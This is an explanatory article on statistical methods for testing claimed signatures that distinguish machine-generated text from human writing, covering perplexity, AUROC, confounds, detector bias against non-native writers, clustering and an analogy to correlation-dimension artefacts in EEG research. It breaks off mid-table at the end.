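# Validating statistical signatures said to separate machine outputs from human ones

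## What a claimed signature is and how it is scored

Researchers and companies have looked for measurable traces that distinguish machine-made articles, pictures and music from human work. A statistical signature is a statistic that someone claims takes systematically different values on machine outputs and on human ones. Candidates include how far a file shrinks under compression, how much the predictability of a text varies from word to word, and fractal exponents, which describe how the roughness of a pattern changes with scale. Teachers, publishers and platforms want such a statistic because a text carries no record of who or what wrote it. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, points out that origin is a property of the process behind a text and that nobody observes it in the text itself. People infer it from measurements of the text.

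Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, describe the common rules: greedy search always takes the most probable token, top-k sampling draws from the k most probable, and top-p sampling draws from a set whose size depends on the shape of the distribution. The model, its prompt and its sampling settings make up the generator. Changing any of them can change the statistics of the output, so the model's name alone doesn't fully specify the generator. Researchers compare the machine outputs against a set of human-made items, called the human reference sample.

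### Surprisal, perplexity, entropy and burstiness

Anyone can run a language model over a finished text, whoever wrote it, and look up the probability the model gave each word based on the words before it. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of that probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with probability one half has 1 bit, and a word with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits.

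| Word | Rain | fell | on | the | roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in context | 1/32 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The mean surprisal is 15/5 = 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to that mean, here 8. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options. If we replace just one of the five words, "roof", with "piano" and give it a probability of 1/512, or 9 bits, the mean rises to 4 bits and the perplexity doubles to 16.

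Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to measure it, so a cutoff should be reported with its model. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this dependence with the five-word text "red red red red blue". A model that gives three colours equal probability has a perplexity of 3 on it, while a model that assigns red a probability of 80% and each other colour 10% has a perplexity of 1.89. GPTZero, a company that sells a detector, has published a rule of thumb that a text with a perplexity above 85 is more likely than not to have a human source. When *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured perplexity with the older model GPT-2 on 200 samples from a detection benchmark, the human texts averaged 40.0, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 19.3. A cutoff of 85 would be more than two standard deviations above that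 average.

Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by the probability a model gives each one. Suppose that after "Rain" the model gives "falls" a probability of 1/2, "fell" 1/4, and "is" and "was" 1/8 each. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, whichever word comes next. If that word is "fell", its surprisal is 2 bits.

"Burstiness" has no settled definition. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* defines it as how much perplexity varies over a document. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes an older linguistic sense, the uneven scattering of a particular word through a text, but itself uses the standard deviation of sentence lengths divided by their mean. On that measure, sentences of 4, 12 and 20 words score 0.54, and sentences of 11, 12 and 13 words score 0.07. If burstiness is instead the standard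 deviation of surprisal, it is 1.4 bits for the "roof" sentence and 2.8 bits for the "piano" sentence. Two reports that machine text has "low burstiness" may therefore be about different quantities.

The standard argument for expecting any of these to differ between people and machines, given by Tang, Chuang and Hu (2023) in *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts*, is that models concentrate on common patterns in their training data, which makes their text easy for another model to predict, while people write in a wider range of styles. For burstiness, GPTZero's founder Edward Tian argues in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that short-term memory discourages people from writing similar things twice, whereas models apply the same rule to every next word.

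### From a score to a label

A score is the number a detector or metric assigns to one item. To turn scores into labels, someone has to choose a threshold and call everything on one side of it machine-made. For example, suppose a detector is meant to give higher scores to more machine-like texts. It gives five human texts scores of 12, 25, 31, 48 and 66, and five machine texts scores of 40, 55, 71, 80 and 93.

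| Label as machine if score is at least | Human texts wrongly labelled | False positive rate | Machine texts correctly labelled | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 35 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The false positive rate is the share of human items labeled as machine, and the true positive rate is the share of machine items labeled as machine. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

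That area is the probability that a random machine item scores higher than a random human one. The ten texts make 25 human–machine pairs. The machine text scoring 40 beats three human texts, the one scoring 55 beats four, and the other three beat all five, so the AUROC is (3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5)/25 = 0.88. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means that the ranking is reversed. On passages in Kazakh, *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that a public detector had an AUROC of 0.292 and wrongly labelled 81.4% of the human passages. A reversed ranking still contains information. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, reached an AUROC of about 0.91 with perplexity after reversing the direction in which they read the score. But anyone who reverses a score after seeing the labels has used the labels to improve the result, so a claimed signature should specify its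 direction.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. A school that uses a detector to accuse students can't accept a 40% false positive rate, even if the AUROC is high, so researchers also report the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, commonly 1%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports both figures for each detector it tests. The toy set is too small to provide the second figure. With five human texts, the smallest false positive rate above zero is 20%, and observing a rate of 1% requires at least a hundred.

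### Null hypotheses, and data that come in order

The 0.88 could be due to chance. A null hypothesis is the simpler explanation that a test tries to rule out, and the natural one here is that the score is unrelated to origin, so that every set of five texts from the ten was equally likely to be the machine ones. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Of the 252 ways to pick five texts from ten, 7 give an AUROC of 0.88 or more, so the p-value is 7/252, or about 0.028. Someone who had not said beforehand which group should score higher would also have to count the 7 equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.056, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

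*The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's guidance on interpreting p-values. Two of its six principles, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists, matter most for signatures: a p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and it does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

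Many proposed signatures depend on order as well as on averages. A time series is a sequence of measurements in order, such as the intervals between heartbeats or the surprisal of each successive word. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps. For the alternating series 2, 4, 2, 4, ..., it is −1 at a shift of one step and +1 at a shift of two. A power spectrum divides the variation in a series among slow and fast rhythms, or frequencies. The alternating series has all its power at one cycle every two steps, a slowly drifting series has most of its power at low frequencies, and a series of independent random draws has its power spread evenly across frequencies. Autocorrelation and the power spectrum contain the same information, and the Fourier transform converts one into the other.

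*Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language* (2025) looks for such rhythms in surprisal. *WaveDetect* (2026) treats a text's token probabilities as a signal and proposes that human writing produces irregular spikes, which top-k and top-p sampling smooth away by cutting off improbable words. For such claims, the null hypothesis must also include an assumption about order, for instance that the series has a certain autocorrelation and is otherwise random. Researchers often represent this hypothesis with surrogate data, which are artificial series that keep chosen properties of the original and randomise everything else.

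### Three claims of rising strength

Reports of a signature tend to conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that the group averages differ, that a test can classify single items, and that the difference persists because of how machines generate output.

A difference in averages needs two fairly chosen samples, a test against a null hypothesis and an estimate of size. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had the model GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite news articles and compared 496 originals with their rewrites. Mean surprisal was 2.952 for the human articles and 2.755 for the rewrites, with a p-value near 10⁻⁷⁷. That settles the question of averages for this generator and these articles. It does much less for anyone holding a single article. The standard deviations were 0.228 and 0.188, so the groups overlap heavily. If both followed bell curves,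 the AUROC would be about 0.75, and a threshold that mislabelled 1% of the human articles would catch roughly 4% of the rewrites. The p-value is so small partly because the test compared each rewrite with its own original, which removes differences of topic, and a suspicious essay arrives without its twin. (Cekini and colleagues were studying reading effort and did not propose surprisal as a detector.)

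Classification claims need error rates measured on items not used to build the detector, at a false positive rate the user could accept. Some detectors do very well by this standard. Language models that Baidya and colleagues trained on labelled examples reached AUROCs of at least 0.994 on new texts from the same collection. In the Kazakh evaluation that exposed the backwards detector, a simple classifier trained on 23 surface statistics, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the rate of punctuation, reached an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 78.8% of the text from familiar generators at a false positive rate of 2.2%.

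A claim of persistence requires more evidence. The difference must keep its direction and a useful size on generators and human samples that were not used to find it. If the claim also names a cause, that cause should lead to testable predictions. For example, if sampling rules smooth the signal, loosening them should bring the spikes back. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim of this strength for compressibility, calling it a "persistent structural signature of probabilistic generation". Supporting such a claim takes evidence more like that in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 284 linguistic features on 30 models and 10 kinds of text. Its classifier's AUROC was 0.969 when it had seen every model and kind of text in training, and 0.883 on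 new kinds of text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. Many individual indicators depended on context. Measures of lexical richness held up best, and they were the only group whose removal consistently hurt performance on unseen model families.

A trained detector can classify texts very well without showing that a signature persists, because training rewards any difference between the two sets of files. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) describes a benchmark of scientific abstracts on which four formatting features, the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotes and long dashes, gave an AUROC of 0.996. The human abstracts had kept the line wrapping of their source files, while the machine abstracts had come from a programming interface as unbroken blocks. This cue is not a property of machine writing, and anyone can erase it by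 reflowing the text. Two other collections had almost no such cue, yet word choice alone separated their classes nearly perfectly. A detector can also continue to classify texts after its developer drops the signature it was said to rely on. In autumn 2023, GPTZero replaced perplexity and burstiness, the statistics whose mechanism it had explained to the public, with a deep-learning system.

### An older case of the same problem

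Physiologists have faced a similar problem since the 1980s, when researchers began proposing statistics to separate healthy hearts from diseased ones, or one brain state from another in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. They explained these statistics by deterministic chaos, in which a fixed rule with no randomness produces output that looks random. Other researchers then spent decades retesting both the statistics and the explanation. Whether the normal heart rate is chaotic was still unsettled enough in 2008 for the journal *Chaos* to open a series on controversial topics with that question. For that debate, PhysioNet's *Is the Normal Heart Rate Chaotic?* supplied 15 recordings of roughly 100,000 heartbeat intervals each, from healthy people and from patients with heart failure or atrial fibrillation, because the lack of openly available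 recordings had been a major obstacle to agreement.

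## Stating the claim and building a fair comparison

Even with shared data, researchers can argue about a signature for years if nobody has said what result would count against it. For example, Wu and colleagues' survey summarised early studies as finding that AI writing has a less varied vocabulary than human writing and is about twice as long. If a new experiment finds that AI vocabulary is more varied, a defender of the original claim can reply that the researchers picked unusual human writers or the wrong model, that essays don't count, or that there is a better measure of variety. A testable claim rules out these replies in advance by specifying six things.

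| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Which humans | Adults writing in English without AI help, half of them native speakers |
| Which generators | Four named versions of ChatGPT, given the essay question and default settings |
| Kind and length of item | Essays answering one exam question that asks for at least 250 words |
| Direction | Machine essays have a lower share of distinct words in a run of 50 words, averaged over all such runs |
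| Smallest useful size | A gap of at least 2.3 standard deviations |
| Proposed cause | Sampling rules cut off improbable words, so loosening the cutoff should raise the machine share |

The figure of 2.3 comes from the intended use. Suppose human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a school is willing to accuse 1% of honest students. It must set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the human average. The school catches half of the machine essays if their average lies at that threshold, and a gap of that size corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. With a gap of one standard deviation, it would catch only 9% of them. A linguist who only wants to describe how the groups differ could accept a much smaller gap. For that purpose, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average human–machine difference by the standard error of the difference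 between two consecutive passages of human text, so that ordinary variation in human writing sets the unit.

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) reports an experiment close to the one in the table. The researchers gave a question from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, to 240 adults, half of them native speakers, and thirty times to each of ChatGPT 3.5, 4, o4 mini and 4.5. The machine essays scored higher than the human ones on the 50-word measure, by about 2.4 standard deviations, judging from the paper's test statistic. The claim in the table would therefore have failed because the difference ran the other way, and the gap was large enough to be useful to anyone who had predicted that direction. The two newer models had more varied vocabulary than the two older ones, and Kendro and colleagues note that earlier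 studies had often found older models less varied than people. The survey's summary may have been accurate for the models of its day, but its wording covered every model.

The last row of the table pairs the proposed cause with a prediction, and *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) does the same for the idea that models rely on stock phrases. The paper predicts that the most common phrases will be more frequent in machine text than in human text. The proposed reason is that a model handles a phrase as a sequence of embeddings, numerical representations that place similar words close together, so it can swap in a synonym or a different ending. If so, the gap should widen once a researcher reduces every word to its dictionary form, so that "walks" and "walked" count as the same word. If it doesn't widen, the difference may still be real, but the explanation becomes doubtful.

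All of this should be on record before anyone computes the scores, because a feature or cutoff chosen after seeing the results will seem better than it is. Kirichenko registered the design, hypotheses and analysis rules of his Russian study beforehand and published later changes as dated amendments. He added the plan for comparing his four scoring procedures after the first had produced its result but before the other three had run, and he discloses this in the paper.

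### How the comparison sample can create a difference

Statisticians call a difference like the line wrapping in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's benchmark a confound, because it separates the two sets of texts for a reason other than who wrote them. Length is the simplest confound. The ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a text gets longer, because writers reuse common words. A writer who uses 125 different words in a 250-word essay, a ratio of 0.50, might use only 200 in a 500-word essay, a ratio of 0.40. The human corpus in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* has 122,758 distinct words among about 8 million, a ratio of 0.015. If machine texts are twice as long as human ones, they will have a lower ratio and look more repetitive, even if the two vocabularies are equally varied. Averaging the ratio over runs of 50 words, as Kendro and colleagues did, avoids the problem, and so does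 cutting all texts to the same length.

Topic and genre affect almost every statistic of a text. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, therefore used a different human collection for each setting: subtitles for chat, StackExchange posts for coding sessions, and student essays for essays. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models they tested used more rare word sequences than the human texts, contrary to the usual expectation that machine text is more predictable. If they had compared the coding sessions with subtitles, file names alone could have produced that result. The match is still approximate for chat, since scripted dialogue isn't much like a conversation with an assistant. It is closest for the essays, where students and models answered the same seven assignments. But Clark and colleagues kept only student essays that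 had scored 5 or 6 out of 6, so their human sample consists of good student writers.

The prompt matters too. In Kirichenko's main experiment, four generation channels, each using a different model family, wrote texts for 45 tasks. Each task came in three wordings, which ranged from a neutral technical specification to a request to avoid the typical features of machine text. He scored the texts with a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, a metric based on an open language model, and a language model acting as judge. Each comparison was between texts from the same channel, so only the wording of the task differed. All four scores shifted by more than chance would explain, but three moved one way and the judge's moved the other. Because wording alone can shift the scores, a corpus in which people and machines had different instructions can't show how much of the difference between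 their texts is due to origin.

Formatting can have an equally large effect. In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing the emphasis markers left the wording unchanged but shifted where the software separated headings from prose. This changed the verdict from confidently machine to human for every model to which the test applied.

A further problem is that some supposedly human texts collected after late 2022 contain machine text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 50% fewer pronouns in essays that people wrote with language models than in unaided essays. If unaided essays have 10 pronouns per 100 words, machine text has 5, and a fifth of the supposedly human sample is machine text, the sample will average 9, and the measured gap will shrink from 5 to 4. A detector that made no mistakes would appear to have a false positive rate of 20%. The change in human writing may go beyond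 such cases, since Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts which found that language models were making writing styles more alike.

Many researchers avoid this by using older text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before the release of ChatGPT, and Kirichenko's human texts all predate 2022. But older texts discuss older subjects, and a language model may have seen them in training, which would lower their surprisal regardless of who wrote them.

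### Non-native writers: the 2023 finding and its retests

The best-known confound is the writer's command of the language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified the American essays almost perfectly but labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as machine-made. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the others.

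Besides language, the two groups of writers differed in age, task and reason for writing. But Liang and colleagues ran a second experiment that changed only the word choice in the same essays. When they had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. Having it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays raised their share from 5% to 57%. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after a machine had edited them, so they were responding more to word choice than to whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, by then an old model.

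Retests on larger samples have had more mixed results. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, 10,664 of them by English learners. Most detectors were more likely to call the learners' essays machine-made, but the effect was usually small. Learners' essays scored higher on average by 0.18 on one version of the detector DeTeCtive, 0.14 on Ghostbuster and 0.01 on Binoculars. The difference was 0.001 on Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, with an AUROC of 0.994 on a matching benchmark.

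Stowe and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for essay length and perplexity. Adjusting for length makes sense, but adjusting for perplexity is more questionable because Liang and colleagues thought the bias arose from low perplexity, and holding it constant can hide part of the bias. The raw differences don't have that problem. In a breakdown by subgroup, seven detectors flagged essays by non-White learners significantly more often than other essays, and only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain part of that contrast, since there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a smaller group needs a larger difference to reach significance.

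Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared versions of the same document by the same author, using 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing service and the professionally edited version of each. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as free of machine text, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100%. Those extremes are hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled every detector's output and applied the same fixed cutoff to all 13. The changes after editing are more informative. The same edits raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of the trained classifier MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6%.

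There is no single answer to whether detectors penalise non-native writers, so anyone proposing a signature has to measure its false positive rate on them. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) gives a reason to expect trouble from scores based on likelihood. If machine text stands out by being typical, a score that finds it will also flag people who write typically. Other statistics may avoid this problem. Kendro and colleagues found no significant difference in vocabulary measures among eight groups of people who differed in education and native language. With 30 people per group, they could have missed a small difference, but on five of the six measures every human group differed significantly from every ChatGPT version.

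### Parallel corpora

A researcher can remove several confounds by deriving the machine text from the human text, so that each machine item is paired with a human one on the same subject. Linguists call such collections parallel corpora. The main example is the Human-AI Parallel English Corpus (HAP-E), which Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) built for *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

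Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 human texts from six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and television and film scripts. From each text they took two consecutive passages of about 500 words. They gave the first passage to a model and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, of which two were base models, which only continue text, and two were instruction-tuned, which means Meta had trained them further to follow requests. They then compared each model's text with the second human passage on 66 grammatical and stylistic features defined by the linguist Douglas Biber, such as the rate of passive verbs.

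GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, ...") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "development", at 2.1 times. A classifier using the 66 features correctly identified which of seven sources a passage came from 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its errors were between closely related models. It labelled 4.2% of machine passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as machine-written. These results are strong evidence of a difference in style, but a 9.8% false positive rate is too high for a school to accept.

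The base versions of Llama used the features at rates close to the human ones, but the instruction-tuned versions did not, so instruction tuning is the likely source of much of the difference. This makes it harder to attribute the style to machine generation itself. The pattern also carried over unevenly to other texts. Classifiers that separated human text from one particular model's text typically kept an accuracy of 93% to 98% on a second parallel corpus of general English. On scientific abstracts, where the machine versions came from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on the base models did no better than chance.

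Pairing doesn't remove every confound. Models sometimes refused or gave unusable answers, so Reinhart and colleagues kept only the texts that all six models completed, 8,290 of 12,000. If models refuse some subjects more than others, the remaining texts underrepresent those subjects. The instruction-tuned Llama models overused the word "continuation" because some of their outputs began by introducing the text as one. The tasks also differed, since the human author knew where the text was going and the model had to continue someone else's first half.

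Other designs hold different things fixed. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, gave the same two questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to six OpenAI models and compared their answers with people's. Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase human reviews of accommodation and then paraphrase its own paraphrases. Their null hypothesis was that the gap between a human review and its paraphrase equals the gap between that paraphrase and the next one. This baseline is useful because any paraphrase changes a text. They found that the machine text remained distinct.

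Clark and colleagues translated each model's sentences into Japanese and back, and looked for features that became rarer afterwards. If a feature disappears but the meaning stays the same, the feature came from the model's wording. But machine translation tends to use common expressions whatever the source text, so human sentences would probably show some of the same drop.

### Clustering: why 6,000 texts can count as 20

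The smaller Llama base model used the name "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate in HAP-E, largely because one document repeated it 308 times, which amounts to a single event. Similarly, a thousand essays from one generator reflect the same training and tendencies, so they provide a lot of evidence about that generator but little about machines in general.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the scores of texts from one generator are. It is the share of the variation in a score that comes from differences between generators. At 0, knowing the generator doesn't help predict the score, and at 1, all texts from one generator have the same score.

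The correlation makes averages less precise than they would be if the scores were independent. If scores have variance σ², the average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the variance of the sum, so the variance of the average is (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of texts by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent texts that would give the same precision.

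With six generators, 1,000 texts from each and a correlation of 0.3 between texts from the same generator, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7. The 6,000 texts give as much information as 6,000/300.7, or about 20, independent texts. The next table compares this with other ways of collecting texts at the same correlation.

| Generators | Texts from each | Total texts | Design effect | Effective texts |
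|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 300.7 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 30.7 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 15.7 | 38.2 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 3.7 | 162.2 |

Collecting ten times as many texts from the same six generators adds half an effective text. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of generators divided by the correlation, here 6/0.3 = 20, so only more generators can raise that limit. Treating the 6,000 texts as independent would give the machine average a 95% margin of error of 0.025 standard deviations. With 20 effective texts the margin is 0.44, and it grows to about 0.58 after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating how much generators vary from only six of them.

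The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and researchers have to estimate the correlation for each statistic. If a statistic takes nearly the same value in every generator, the correlation is close to zero, and at 0.01 the same 6,000 texts would count as about 546 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the generators are independent, which is often untrue. The six models in HAP-E come from two companies, and the classifier mostly confused larger and smaller versions of the same model, so for a claim about machines in general they count as closer to three generators than six. All four models that Kendro and colleagues tested are versions of ChatGPT. A claim about GPT-4o alone avoids this reduction in effective sample size, though GPT-4o's texts can still cluster by prompt or topic.

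### Splitting data by author, source and generator

Clusters cause a different problem when a researcher trains a detector on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Suppose 40 people have each written ten essays, and a random fifth of the essays goes into the test set. The chance that a given test essay has none of its author's other nine essays in the training set is less than one in a million. The detector can do well on the test by recognising the habits of writers in the training set. A grouped split prevents this by putting all the essays by eight writers in the test set and those by the other 32 in the training set.

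The same rule applies to generators and to any source that contributes several texts, such as a website or newspaper. In a parallel corpus, each human passage and all its machine continuations should stay on the same side of the split, because they share names and subject matter.

El Attar and colleagues measured how much such splits matter. They scored their classifier with macro F1, which gives the human and machine classes equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average score was 0.741 when they trained and tested on the same model family, and 0.624 when they trained on the other families instead. The score fell most for EleutherAI's open models, from 0.881 to 0.527, but rose slightly for OpenAI's models, from 0.555 to 0.610. Testing on a kind of text left out of training lowered the average from 0.903 to 0.800. The score fell from 0.931 to 0.698 for one collection of short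 stories but did not fall for scientific writing.

The right train-test split depends on the claim. Hao trained and tested his detectors on different essays answering the same two GRE questions, and they performed very well on new essays from the model they had trained on. This result is relevant to an exam board that knows its questions in advance, but it doesn't show how the detectors would do on a new question. Similarly, holding out a model family tests a detector on an unfamiliar generator, but only one that existed when the researcher built the corpus, so later models need a separate test.

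Splitting the data into training and test sets can't fix a corpus in which each source supplies only human texts or only machine texts. In Kirichenko's corpus, a classifier given only each document's source identifier reached a median AUROC of 1.0 across 13 grouped splits. Researchers have to prevent this problem while collecting texts. Every source should contribute both human and machine texts, and both should pass through the same cleaning software.

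## Testing the measuring procedure on data with a known answer

Even when a researcher matches topics, prompts and lengths, a reported difference can come from the software. The share of distinct words in a text comes from a simple count, so two programs will give the same value. A correlation dimension or a fractal exponent is an estimate based on the slope of a straight line that a program fits to part of a curve. If the data are short, or if neighbouring values resemble each other, the slope can look plausible for the wrong reason. Researchers can check for this by running the same program on artificial data whose answer they already know. In the 1980s, before such checks were routine, several groups reported chaos in the EEG, and later work overturned much of what they had reported.

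### How the correlation dimension works

Physiologists wanted to know how many variables drive the brain's electrical activity, but an electrode records only one voltage. The correlation dimension, a type of fractal dimension, seemed to offer a way to estimate that number from a single recording. Theiler explains in *Estimating the Fractal Dimension of Chaotic Time Series* that the fractal dimension of a chaotic system's long-run behaviour measures its effective degrees of freedom, roughly the number of variables needed to describe its state.

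A simple example shows why one signal can be enough. Starting at 0.2 and repeatedly replacing x with 4x(1 − x) gives the series 0.2, 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on. The series looks random, and its power spectrum is as flat as that of independent random draws, yet each value determines the next. Plotting each value against the one before it reveals the rule, because the points all fall on a single curve, whereas independent random draws would fill the whole square.

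Delay embedding extends this plot to more dimensions. Each run of m successive values becomes one point in m-dimensional space, where m is the embedding dimension. With m = 2, the series 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 becomes the points (1, 3), (3, 2), (2, 5) and (5, 4).

Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia proposed in 1983 to measure the shape of such a cloud by counting close pairs. Grassberger (2007), in *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, defines the correlation sum C(r) as the fraction of all pairs of points that lie closer together than a distance r. For N points,

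C(r) = (number of pairs closer than r) / (N(N − 1)/2).

The four points above make six pairs, with distances of 2.24, 2.24, 2.83, 3.16, 3.16 and 4.12. So C(2.5) is 2/6 and C(3) is 3/6.

The dimension D measures how fast C(r) grows with r. Doubling r doubles the number of neighbours within distance r if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a solid block. C(r) grows as r to the power D, so a plot of log C(r) against log r has slope D. If C(r) rises from 0.001 to 0.008 when r doubles, the slope is log 8 / log 2 = 3.

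The researcher then repeats the calculation with increasing embedding dimension m. Independent random values fill the space at every m, so the slope rises as fast as m. For the series 4x(1 − x), the points stay on a curve and the slope stays near 1. When the slope stops rising, it has saturated, and the value where it settles is the estimate of the correlation dimension. Researchers often interpreted saturation at a low value as a sign of chaos with few variables.

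D is defined in the limit as r shrinks to zero, but a finite recording has hardly any pairs of points that close together. N points make about N²/2 pairs, and a fraction of roughly (r/R)^D of them lie within r of each other, where R is the largest distance in the cloud. For any such pairs to exist, D can't be much more than 2 log N / log(R/r). With 8,192 points and r at a tenth of R, that limit is 7.8, so estimates above about 8 can't be trusted for any system. Grassberger thinks a large part of the literature is questionable because the algorithm is so easy to program that authors underestimated such problems.

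### How noise can imitate a low dimension

The simplest artefact comes from points that are close in time. If a researcher samples a 10 Hz brain rhythm 500 times a second, each cycle has 50 samples, so consecutive points in the embedding are close together. Many of the closest pairs are neighbours on the same stretch of the path. A short stretch of smooth path is nearly a straight line, so these pairs pull the slope towards 1 whatever the system's dynamics.

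Theiler proposed a correction, now known as the Theiler window, which leaves out every pair of points separated by fewer than some number of time steps. In a series of 1,000 points, leaving out pairs up to 50 steps apart removes only 48,725 of 499,500 pairs, or about 10%. To choose the window, Grassberger recommends plotting the close pairs against their separation in time and checking that they don't cluster at short separations.

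Some noise has no suitable window. Osborne and Provenzale (1989), in *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra*, studied random series whose power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^α, so that slow drifts dominate. A random walk, which adds an independent random step each time, has α = 2. No small set of variables generates these series, yet their estimated dimension settles at 2/(α − 1) when α is between 1 and 3.

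Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, explains why such noise gives a dimension of 2/(α − 1). Over T steps the series typically moves a distance proportional to T^H, where H = (α − 1)/2, so it stays within a distance r of its starting point for a time proportional to r^(1/H). In a high enough embedding it rarely comes back, so nearly all the close neighbours of a point are its neighbours in time, and their number grows as r^(1/H). The exponent 1/H is the dimension, which is 2 for a random walk and 4 for noise with α = 1.5. It measures how jagged the path is and has nothing to do with the number of variables. Theiler's window would exclude every pair here, because the autocorrelation lasts as long as the recording, and he writes that a good algorithm would return "a plea for more data" instead of a dimension.

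Real recordings are more likely to resemble noise whose memory fades, but this noise can also produce misleading estimates. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, simulated an autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one (here about 98%) plus fresh noise. With 4,000 points and an embedding dimension of 8, the estimated dimension was about 2.5, where a long enough series would have given 8. Longer series raised the estimate only slowly. A researcher who can't extend a recording would not see this rise and could mistake 2.5 for a real finding.

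Rapp, Albano and colleagues (1993) ran the most direct test in *Filtered noise can mimic low-dimensional chaotic attractors*. They took 8,192 random numbers, made a copy with a filter that weakened the high frequencies, and ran the Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm on both. Laboratory equipment routinely applies similar filters.

| Embedding dimension | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
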